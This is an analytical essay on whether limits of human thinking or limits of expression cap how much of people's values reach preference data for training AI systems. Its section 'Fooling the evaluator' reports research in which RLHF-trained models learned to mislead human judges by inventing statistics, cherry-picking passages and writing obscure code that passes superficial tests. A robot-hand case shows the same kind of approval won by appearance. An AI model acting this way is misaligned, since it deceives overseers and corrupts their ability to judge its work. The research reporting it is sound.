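# Whether limits of thinking or limits of expression restrict what preference data says about human values

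## How a person's values reach training data, and where they can be lost

Preference-based alignment trains an AI system on people's comparisons, ratings or comments so that it does what they want. Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. With enough of these judgments, developers can train a system to produce the kind of answer people pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

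A person's values reach the data in two steps. The person has to work out what those values imply for the case in front of them, then express that judgment as an answer the interface accepts. The system learns only from the answer. Something the person cares about can be lost at either step, and the answer will still look normal. Researchers disagree about which step loses more, and some doubt that there are two separate steps.

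### From a comparison to a score

A woman's father lives alone and has started having falls. She asks a chatbot about moving him into care, and the screen shows her two answers. Answer A is a clear, courteous plan for choosing a home and arranging the move. Answer B proposes a trial stay first and warns that once her father gives up his rented flat, he will have nowhere to go back to if the move turns out badly. Answer A doesn't mention that risk. But answer B is also condescending. It tells her that older people have feelings and suggests that she try talking to him. Two buttons, "A" and "B", appear below the answers.

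Real collection looks much like this. In an early interface from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a labeller talks with the model and chooses between two replies, with room for notes and a general rating. Lambert reproduces it alongside later interfaces that offer ordinary users the same choice or ask only for a thumbs up or down. Some interfaces offer a scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight points with no tie. The extra detail may never reach the reward model, since Anthropic's early work, like other projects, collected answers on eight points and then kept only which reply was preferred for training. Lambert adds that nobody has studied well how small changes to an interface affect how people use it.

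The next step is to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Developers usually take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number for a question and an answer together. They then fit the scores to the recorded comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that Lambert calls the canonical basis for the job. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, the formula gives the probability that a person picks A:

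$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model scores answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 1.5. Then $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65 and $e^{1.5}$ about 4.48, so the predicted chance that the woman picks A is 1.65 / 6.13, or 27%. She clicks A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, here $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31. Had she clicked B, it would have been 0.31. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons, so her click pushes the score of A up and the score of B down. Because the same network scores every answer, her click also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble these two. Later the developer trains the chatbot itself to produce answers that score highly.

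Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 27%. Someone who finds both answers useless can therefore leave the same record as someone who finds both excellent. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in such data is often just the better of the two shown. The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much anyone cares. A gap of one point corresponds to people splitting 73 to 27, whether they feel strongly or could hardly decide.

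Human clicks like hers are now one source of preference data among several. Developers also write down principles and have AI systems rank answers by them. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides, describes this practice as now the default and estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI one costs less than a cent. The slides also report that the leading companies still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert's textbook says the exact balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that later training aims for behaviour that accords with a written constitution, and that crowd workers still carry out "preference selection". In research, convenience can determine where the rankings come from. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes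 a reward model fitted to rankings that language models made guided by a constitution, and names human preferences as another possible source.

A person who writes a rubric or a constitution also has to go through the two steps of working out what matters and finding words for it. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) and preferences are the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks without an automatic check.

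### The chain as a channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, gives the chain a form exact enough to reason with. It has three quantities and a setting:

$$U \rightarrow H \rightarrow Y \quad \text{given } S$$

$U$ is the value target, what the person wants in the case at hand. $H$ is the internal judgement, the verdict they reach in their head. $Y$ is the feedback, the recorded click, rating or comment. $S$ is the context that everyone can see, which in the example includes the question and the two answers. The learning system receives $Y$ and $S$ but never $H$. The arrows represent the assumption that, within a given context, the value target can affect the feedback only through the judgement. If the woman's concern for her father's way home never enters her verdict, it cannot affect her feedback.

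The two losses now have a location. A cognitive limit is a loss of information between $U$ and $H$, and an articulation limit is a loss between $H$ and $Y$. To compare them one needs a measure of information, and Cao uses the standard one. Mutual information is how much, in bits, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Z$,

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

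The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

In a simple case, the value target is only "A suits me better" or "B suits me better", with each equally likely across the people who ask. An outsider then starts with one bit of uncertainty about the target. A click that always matches the target removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. This falls to 0.53 bits if the click matches 90% of the time and to 0.28 bits if it matches 80% of the time, so being wrong one time in five loses almost three quarters of the information. A coin toss carries none.

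Cao defines the capacity of each stage as the most information it can pass on, given what people can do at that stage:

$$C_{\text{cog}}(s)=\sup_{\mathcal F_{\text{cog}}} I_s(U;H), \qquad C_{\text{art}}(s)=\sup_{\mathcal F_{\text{art}}} I_s(H;Y)$$

Here $s$ is a particular context, and $I_s$ is mutual information within that context. The set $\mathcal F_{\text{cog}}$ contains every way a person in that context could get from values to a judgement, and $\mathcal F_{\text{art}}$ contains every way they could get from a judgement to a recorded answer. The supremum (sup) is the best that each set allows, so cognitive capacity describes the person thinking about the case as well as they can, and articulation capacity describes them reporting the result as well as they can.

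These are not quite capacities in the textbook sense. An engineer calculates a telephone line's capacity using the mix of signals that suits the line best. Cao instead explicitly takes as given the mix of values that people bring to the context. If everybody who asked about care homes wanted the same thing, there would be no uncertainty to remove, and the cognitive capacity would be zero however well they thought. A low figure can therefore reflect agreement among people as well as poor thinking, and anyone reading it as a fault of human reasoning would first have to rule out agreement.

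What joins the stages is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. In a chain like this one, a later stage cannot contain more information about the start than an earlier stage passed on. Imagine an observer who could read the woman's judgement directly. That observer could predict her click as well as anyone, and seeing the actual click would add nothing about her values that the judgement had not already given away. It follows that

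$$I_s(U;Y)\;\le\;\min\{C_{\text{cog}}(s),\;C_{\text{art}}(s)\}$$

The smaller of the two capacities, cognitive or expressive, limits how much information about a person's values reaches the data. If thinking passes on at most 0.28 bits about the value target, a better answer format cannot raise the total above 0.28 bits. Likewise, a person who knows exactly what they want can convey only as much as the answer format and their ability to express themselves allow. Cao believes that the cognitive capacity is usually the smaller one, and uses this limit to derive a minimum error for any system that learns through such a channel.

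Cao remarks that one should not expect to reach the cap. One reason is that both stages can lose information. If the judgement matches the value target 80% of the time and the click matches the judgement 90% of the time, the cap is the smaller of 0.28 and 0.53 bits. But the click agrees with the target only when both stages succeed or both fail, which happens 74% of the time (0.72 + 0.02). That agreement carries about 0.17 bits. Neither limit then accounts for the whole loss, and repairing either stage would help.

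Cao goes further, arguing that the best way to think and the best way to report may not suit each other. Suppose the woman's judgement has two unrelated parts, a view on which answer protects her father and an impression of which one opens more pleasantly, and that her click follows only the second. This is plausible, since Lambert lists an outsized influence of an answer's first words among the known biases of preference data. Her judgement then holds a full bit of information about what she wants, and her click holds a full bit about her judgement, so both stages would look flawless if measured separately. But her click holds no information about what she wants, because it reflects only her impression of the openings.

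Cao then takes the smaller capacity within each context and averages the results over contexts. The order of these steps matters. Suppose half of all questions are hard to think through but easy to answer, with a cognitive capacity of 0.2 bits and an articulation capacity of 0.9 bits, while the other half are the opposite. Each capacity averages 0.55 bits, but the average cap is 0.2 bits. Preference data as a whole may therefore have no single bottleneck, and a finding about care homes may not carry over to jokes or computer code.

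Cao proposes a framework but does not estimate either capacity for any real group of people. The paper leaves that estimation to future work.

### The same click, twice

The woman can now go through the chain in two versions.

In one version she is tired, reads both answers in a couple of minutes, and misses that answer A leaves out the tenancy. Answer B mentions it, but in the middle of a paragraph that has already annoyed her, and she does not connect it to her father. It matters a great deal to her that he should be able to come home. If someone had asked her, "What if he hates it there?", she would have seen the point at once and chosen B. Instead, she judges A to be better and clicks "A". The click accurately records her judgement, but she made that judgement without considering something she values, so the loss is cognitive. A comment box would not have helped, because she would have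 sincerely written that A was clearer and kinder.

In the other version, she takes the warning seriously and also notices that answer B is condescending. She thinks the tenancy matters most and a trial stay is a good idea, but she does not want a machine to speak to her like that. She would like B's advice in A's manner, but the screen offers only "A" or "B". After some hesitation, she clicks "A" because she does not want to reward the lecture. Her judgment was intact, but a single click could not express all of it, and more time to reflect would not have changed that.

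Both versions enter the dataset as "A over B", so training lowers the scores of B and its warning in both. In the second version, she valued that warning above everything else in either answer. The dataset does not record that she rejected B for its condescension.

Whether the second version loses anything depends on what the value target $U$ includes. If $U$ is only her ranking of these two answers, her truthful click on A conveys it completely. The click conveys only a small part of $U$ if $U$ covers what she wants from an answer to her question. This broader definition is closer to what developers need, because the reward model will also score answers she has never seen, and for those it matters whether she objected to the advice or to the tone. Either definition is reasonable, though, and much of the disagreement over how much expression loses comes from choosing different ones.

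### Two ways to fail at saying it

The articulation limit can come from the response format, which is the set of answers a person is allowed to give, or from the person's ability to express a judgement. These two sources need different fixes.

The format's limits are easier to specify. A single answer chosen from $k$ options can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so two buttons allow 1 bit, a five-point scale about 2.3, and an eight-point scale 3. People reach these maximums only if they use all the options equally often and without error. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025) surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions, including whether the choice set is binary, discrete or infinite. They observe that commercial chat systems often limit people to binary choices. A wider set can also let a person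 express a different kind of information. A scale would let the woman record that she only just preferred A, but not why, whereas separate ratings for advice and tone would capture what her click left out.

An empty text box doesn't restrict an annotator much, but she may still fail to express her judgment. She might write "B felt off" because she reacted to the condescension in response B but couldn't name it, or because she had the words but not the energy to type them. Metz and colleagues treat the effort of giving feedback as separate from its expressiveness (how well it lets people communicate what they intend), and note that demonstrations and descriptions generally demand more of people than brief reactions do. A more open format can therefore make feedback depend more on the annotator's ability to give it.

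"B felt off" could also reflect a limit of either expression or thinking. If she had definitely judged that the answer talked down to her but could not find the phrase, the loss lies in expression. If she had only a vague discomfort that she never turned into a judgement, the loss came earlier, in her thinking. An observer could not tell the two cases apart. Cao's model does not help here, because it puts everything between judgement and record into a single set, $\mathcal F_{\text{art}}$, whether the obstacle is a missing button or a missing word. A developer who found a low articulation capacity would know that something was wrong, but not whether to redesign the screen or help the person using it.

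Information can also be lost after a person has answered. A developer may reduce an eight-point rating to "A over B", or run a comment through a program that classifies it as negative, neutral or positive (a simple conversion that Metz and colleagues describe). The effect on training is much the same as if the person had never had the richer format. This is neither a cognitive nor an articulation limit as defined here, because the recorded feedback was fuller than what the developer used. The form a person fills in is therefore a poor guide to how much of their answer the system learns from.

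The remedy also depends on where the values are lost. If people mostly fail to work out what their values imply, developers should spend their money on giving them time, facts and help with reasoning before they choose. If people know what they value but cannot express it, developers should spend it on better forms and questions. If people have no finished judgement to report when they choose, both plans rest on a mistake about what a preference is. We therefore need to know how much of what people value is lost in thinking, how much is lost in expression, and whether the two can be separated.

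## The case that thinking is the limit

Cao calls cognitive capacity the "typical bottleneck", meaning that it usually limits how much of a person's values preference data can capture. If that is right, a developer who replaces two buttons with a long questionnaire will mostly collect a fuller account of the same unfinished thinking.

Cao starts from bounded rationality, the idea, usually traced to the economist Herbert Simon, that people decide with limited time, attention and ability to calculate. Cao cites a 1955 paper by Simon for the claim that people often "satisfice", meaning they stop at an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The woman asking about care homes satisfices if she finds answer A clear and kind and doesn't ask what it leaves out. Cao also cites later work in cognitive science, in which people accept somewhat worse decisions to save mental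 effort, and concludes that a judgement is a compressed version of what the person values.

These grounds don't show that thinking is the tighter limit. Some of the work Cao cites concerns communication, and Cao's conclusion describes both judgement and articulation as limited in capacity. The theorems don't show it either, since they would still hold if expression were always the worse stage. The claim about thinking therefore needs other evidence, and Cao points to one set of experiments for a concrete mechanism behind the loss between values and judgement.

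### Planning with a simplified picture

The experiments come from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature* in 2022. Psychologists had mostly assumed that people picture a whole situation and then take shortcuts in working out what to do, as a chess player does by looking only a few moves ahead. Ho and colleagues proposed that people also choose what to include in the picture. For example, someone dragging a coffee table across a living room may think about the table and ignore the sofa. This makes planning easier, but they will back into the sofa if it is in the way.

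In the theory, a good picture is one that leads to a good plan without containing much:

$$\text{value}(c)=W(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here $c$ is the set of details in the picture, $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to that picture, $W(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the real situation, and $|c|$ is the number of details the person has to consider. Suppose every move in a maze subtracts one point, the best route takes 12 moves, and overlooking a certain obstacle adds 5 moves. An empty picture is worth −17. A picture with that obstacle in it is worth −12 − 1 = −13. Adding a second obstacle, in a corner the route never touches, lowers the value to −14, so the ideal planner notices only the first.

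To test whether people do this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. After each maze, the participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the theory predicted, they reported more awareness of the obstacles that a good simplified picture would include than of the rest. A second set of mazes contained obstacles that lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. This time 78 people had to say which of two places had held an obstacle, and the theory again predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

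What people remembered could have come from looking at the maze or moving through it instead of planning, so the researchers ran two control groups. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered, the theory still explained part of what the planners remembered. It also predicted which obstacles people chose to uncover with the mouse when the obstacles were hidden at first.

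This is good evidence that people leave things out before they start reasoning, but weaker evidence that they lose their values in the process. Ho and colleagues assume that the simplified task has the same goal as the real one, and every participant knew the goal, which was to reach a marked square. Participants left out information about the maze, most of which they didn't need. They could ignore an obstacle in an unused corner and still find the best route, so a much simpler picture of the maze can still lead to the right decision.

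*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a program that starts simulating what will happen, looks where the simulation leads, and adds an object to its picture only when the object seems likely to matter. The program takes in a small share of the objects and still makes useful predictions. If people work like this, compression is often a sign of efficient thinking, so Cao needs cases where compression removes something that would have changed the verdict.

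The tenancy is such a case, much like the distant obstacles in the second set of mazes, which mattered even though they were far from the route. People tended to notice those obstacles, but a maze shows every obstacle at once and everyone knows what an obstacle does. The woman had to find one clause in an irritating paragraph and work out for herself what it meant for her father. Ho and colleagues leave open how time and effort affect which details people include, and a developer would need to know that before applying the maze results to an annotator with a queue of comparisons.

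### Ten bits per second

A more dramatic argument comes from neuroscience. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion. They did no new experiments. According to Neith's article *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng searched a century of studies, along with popular articles and Guinness World Records, for tasks whose speed somebody had measured. The article appeared in the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, where both researchers work.

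Typing is their simplest example. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, and about one bit per character, that gives

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

A character carries so little information because English is predictable enough that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists depend on this predictability, and they type much more slowly when they copy random letters, even though the keys are no further apart. That suggests something other than the reach of their fingers limits their speed, although they have also practised common sequences of letters far more than random ones.

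Other tasks separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did so in roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits per second, and the champion at memorising strings of ones and zeros about 5. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, so the headline figure of ten is a rough order of magnitude.

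Zheng and Meister use the figure to argue against many people's feeling that their inner life is much richer than anything they can say or write. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to solve this "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this belief the Musk illusion. A person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it feel as if they could think them all at once, but they will think them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, so he could just as well use a telephone.

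Zheng and Meister draw the same lesson for medical devices. They write that companies spent decades trying to restore sight by feeding camera signals into the eye, yet every patient remained legally blind. They argue that a computer could describe the scene aloud instead, since people extract only a few bits a second from what they see. Most paralysed people can speak, so they could also direct a robotic limb with a few words and leave the details to the robot.

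In an industry reply, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle largely accepts that people make decisions at somewhere between 10 and 50 bits per second, but objects that they care about more than decisions. Angle writes for Paradromics, which builds high-data-rate brain implants and has an obvious commercial interest in people wanting more bandwidth. In an imaginary fairground game, a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. Each picture calls for one bit. A paralysed player could "play" by sending that bit to a robot, but would miss the fun of throwing. Angle makes the same objection to replacing sight with narration.

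Commercial interest doesn't make this wrong, and it is a fair point about what implants are for. It matters less for preference data, because a developer wants to know what the woman prefers and doesn't need to reproduce how it feels to prefer it. Angle's other point, that a camera with eight pixels could not read a number plate even though the plate holds only a few characters, does apply to preference data. A person's judgement could also contain very little information and still need a detailed instrument to pick it up, so people could think slowly and the answer form could still be too crude to record their judgements.

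The bigger problem with using the 10 bits per second figure as evidence for Cao is that it doesn't show that thinking is slower than expression. In the speedcubing example, competitors spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, and Zheng and Meister conclude that the rates of perception and movement are well matched. If people take in and put out information at the same rate, neither process is the bottleneck. The figure does count against the view that people have a vast store of finished thoughts that they type too slowly to express.

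How much the woman can think also depends on how much time she has. At 10 bits per second, she could process 1,200 bits in two minutes, while a choice between two buttons records at most one bit. A defender of the cognitive case can reply that she spends most of that time reading. Two answers of 300 words each come to about 3,000 characters, or 3,000 bits at one bit per character. At the reading speeds Zheng and Meister list, she needs between 67 and 107 seconds to read them, which leaves 13 to 53 seconds to think about her father. This reply is plausible, but it depends on how long the answers are and how much time developers allow, and a general speed limit on the brain determines neither.

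Zheng and Meister also say their method needs a criterion for a correct solution, to tell a deliberate action from a random variation. They leave out dancing and dreaming for that reason. Their method would also exclude deciding how much it matters that a father can come home. Neith reports two further doubts from Caltech. Meister says the tasks involve mostly conscious processing, although he knows of no evidence that unconscious processing is faster. Colin Camerer, an economist there, suspects that the usual experiments don't bring out everything people can do.

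### When the output is too hard to judge

The argument that most worries AI researchers requires only that some outputs be harder to judge than others, whether or not thinking has a general speed limit. People can easily tell whether a poem is about cats, but they have much more trouble telling whether a long proof is correct or a large program is secure. Those are the tasks they most want capable systems to do. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. As systems improve, evaluators become less able to judge their outputs, and training on the evaluators' approval rewards outputs they mistakenly believe are good.

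In an early case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the case to show how feedback can go wrong even when the evaluator's values are sound, since these evaluators wanted a grasp and believed they were approving one.

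Lang and Forré write this down as two sums. They assume that a person cares about certain features of what a system does, such as whether it grasped the ball. Each feature $\omega$ has a weight $R(\omega)$, which says how much the person likes it. If $\lambda(\omega)$ is how far the feature is really present and $\epsilon(\omega)$ is how far the person believes it is, then

$$\text{true value}=\sum_\omega \lambda(\omega)R(\omega),\qquad \text{judged value}=\sum_\omega \epsilon(\omega)R(\omega)$$

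The care-home answers fit this. Suppose the woman gives weight 1 to a clear plan, 1 to courtesy and 3 to protecting her father's option to return home. Answer A is clear and courteous, so it is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Answer B is clear, scores −1 for courtesy and protects that option, so it is worth 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, and she should prefer it. But if she doesn't take in the point about the tenancy, she values B at 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and chooses A, even though her weights are the same.

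The two sums also suggest a correction. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw instead of to the empty hand. Lang and Forré work out when this can recover a person's values and when some ambiguity remains. In practice nobody has an exact list of the features a person uses, and the paper offers only a preliminary proposal for approximating it with a large AI model.

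The paper separates three obstacles that the phrase "thinking is the limit" tends to combine. The person may not see everything the system did, as in the robot hand example, where better cameras would help. They may see everything but be unable to work out its features, as with a proof they can't follow. Or they may know all the features but have incomplete access to their own weights, and so be unable to compute an overall value. Only the third obstacle concerns self-knowledge, and the main part of the paper sets it aside by assuming that the person can work out and report the judged value exactly. That is a reasonable way to isolate mistaken beliefs, but because the theory assumes perfect expression, it can't be used to determine whether mistaken beliefs do more harm than poor expression.

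### Fooling the evaluator

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a system harder to judge in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models were small, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the percentages describe an older generation of systems. The design is still useful here because it kept the evaluators' time limit and answer form the same and changed only the system whose work they judged.

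On the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question, chose one of two possible answers, and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. On the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and earned more when they were right.

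Every evaluator judged outputs from the models both before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers trained one version of the reading model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, after a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

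| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain this, because they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540).

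The models had learned to get past people's checks. The reading model invented statistics, picked out helpful fragments of the passage and kept its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators fell back on tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

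This is the best experimental support for the cognitive case. The answer form had five steps and the question needed only a yes or a no, so all the evaluators could express what they thought. Under the channel model, if working and broken programs were equally common and evaluators erred equally often on both, a verdict that is wrong 31.3% of the time would carry about 0.10 bits about whether the program works, and one that is wrong 45.7% of the time would carry about 0.005 bits. The real data may not meet those conditions, but nearly all the information can evidently be lost before evaluators fill in the form.

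Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their result doesn't measure what more time would do. They also say that they didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. The judgements behind the reward in the first row came from people working without a time limit, and the model trained on that reward still learned to mislead, which suggests that more time alone wouldn't solve the problem. But Wen and colleagues note that ordinary preference data often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison, so real conditions may be worse than the experiment's.

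A natural response is to help the evaluator. Saunders and colleagues in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, had language models write critiques that point out faults in an output. A critique changes what the person notices but not how they can record their verdict, so if it improves their verdicts, their thinking must have been limiting them. Wen and colleagues credit Saunders and colleagues with testing their method on subtle, misleading errors, and complain that most work on assisting evaluators doesn't do this. Such tests matter because a critique that catches careless mistakes may help little when a model has learned to avoid the mistakes people look for.

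All this evidence concerns correctness, which is unusual among the things people value. Nearly everyone who asks for a program wants one that works, and a benchmark can check whether it does. Mistakes of fact do still hide values, since the woman can't give weight to the tenancy if she doesn't know it is at risk. But if she learned from a critique that the plan gives up the flat, she would still have to decide how much that mattered compared with everything else. Developers can't learn from experiments scored on correctness whether people make that judgement badly, or whether a critique would help them make it or simply push them towards the critic's view.

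### Three psychiatrists

Work on mental health gets closer to values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 responses by four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, possible harm and whether the system was clear about its own limits. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising.

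The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. The researchers mainly measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses concerning suicide (an average deviation of 0.598 points) than about responses concerning ADHD (0.461 points), a modest gap but probably not due to chance.

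Trained experts disagree about what a chatbot should say to a suicidal person, and some of the data fit the explanation that the task may be beyond them. Their scores for how severe a harm might be and how likely it was were highly correlated (0.914), although these are different questions. Jafari and colleagues infer that the experts relied on an overall sense of risk instead of assessing each factor. This is the kind of simplification Cao has in mind, and here it seems to discard a distinction that the developers wanted.

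Jafari and colleagues nevertheless attribute the disagreement mainly to different clinical philosophies. They interviewed each psychiatrist after the scoring. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly content if they found nothing. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and never try again. Rater C thought about users in different cultures and wanted the system to state its limits openly.

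The scores for clarity about limits support this. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, and explained that a high score required the system to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for the system to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 at 2. That pattern comes from applying a definite standard, not from fatigue or confusion, and Rater C would probably have given the same 2s with more time.

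This also shows that a measure of information can mislead. When a rater gives the same score 92% of the time, each score carries at most about 0.56 bits on average, out of a possible 2.3 on a five-point scale. Rater C judged by one clear standard that nearly every response failed to meet, but someone looking only at the number of bits might think Rater C had made hardly any judgements.

The evidence for coherent philosophies is uneven, though. Jafari and colleagues say that Rater C was consistently strict, giving low scores for quality and high scores for harm. But in one place their paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, and in another it describes 5 as the most harmful score on the harm factors. If 5 meant best, Rater C thought the responses were unusually safe, and the pattern looks much less like general strictness. The interviews also came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists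 may have been giving reasons for scores they had reached some other way. And because nobody scored the same response twice, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

Missing information about the patient could also explain the disagreement. The psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, with no patient in the room and no history. Rater B described having to imagine who was receiving the response, and pointed out that a colleague might imagine somebody else. Two psychiatrists with identical values and unlimited time to think could disagree for this reason alone. The most likely explanation is a mixture of a real difference in standards on the question of limits, a good deal of guessing about the patient, and some shortcuts in judging harm.

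The mixture matters for Cao's purposes because disagreement isn't a measure of cognitive loss. A developer who averages Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 gets a 3, which neither rater believes. Both raters may have expressed their judgements perfectly well, and the developer would have lost both judgements by averaging them.

### Limited compared with what?

Nobody in this debate doubts that thinking is limited. People miss facts, simplify, and accept bad arguments when someone presents them convincingly. Cao makes the stronger claim that thinking usually passes on less than expression does. Supporting that claim requires comparing the two on the same task, but Cao measured neither capacity, and the experiments above don't make the comparison.

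Which limit is tighter depends partly on how much the developer is asking. Whether a program works is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit and two buttons are enough to report it. Any serious loss must then occur in the evaluator's thinking, as it did for Wen and colleagues. Suppose instead that what the woman wants from advice about her father comes down to eight separate yes-or-no points, each equally likely to go either way. She thinks for an evening and gets clear about five. The limits of her thinking have therefore lost three of the eight bits about her values. But if the screen offers only "A" and "B", her click conveys at most one bit, so expression loses at least four of the five she had worked out.

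Those numbers are invented, and a defender of the cognitive case can dispute them. Perhaps people who rate chatbot answers for a minute at a time never form a clear view on five points, or even on one. If so, a more detailed form would capture nothing more, and Cao would be right about most of the preference data that developers collect. The experiments on program correctness can't settle this, because the form could hardly fail to capture the answer to that question. To support the cognitive case, an experiment would need to ask a question on which people's values differ, use a form with room for a full answer, and still get poor answers.

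## The case that expression is the limit

Suppose the woman asking about care homes spends a week comparing the two answers. She rings three homes, talks to her brother and reads her father's tenancy agreement. She still has to click "A" or "B", and the developer receives only that letter. Better thinking may make her choice more reliable, but it doesn't let her tell the developer anything beyond that choice. Someone who believes expression is the tighter limit need only claim that people's judgements usually contain more than their answers can convey, which can be true even if people don't think well.

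### One bit, however long the thought

How much an answer can reveal depends on how hard it was to predict, and the measure of that is entropy. If a fraction $p$ of the people who see a pair of answers click "A", the entropy of one click is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A comparison between two answers gives at most 1 bit of information, when people split evenly. If one answer is so clearly better that 90% of people click "A", it gives only 0.47 bits. Rating answers on a scale gives a little more. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, puts graded answers at about one to two bits in practice, because people use scales noisily, but calls this a modelling assumption.

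That is very little compared with what a person could do in the same time. As Wu, Ouyang and colleagues report in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers at OpenAI took about 90 seconds to compare two short summaries of a passage they had already read. At the rate of 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour,

$$90\ \text{s}\times 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}=900\ \text{bits}$$

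The click records at most one of them.

Most of the 900 bits of behaviour the labeller could have produced in that time have nothing to do with values, but the argument holds without them. If only 1% of the bits would have given the developer information about what makes a summary good, that is still nine bits, and the label can carry only one.

Nixon also proves a more general result, that an agent that draws finer distinctions than its partner can't convey all of them below a certain rate of communication, whatever code the two agree on. In Nixon's application, though, the AI system draws the finer distinctions and the human receives them. The theorem supports the idea that some minimum rate exists, but it doesn't establish how much people need to tell a machine.

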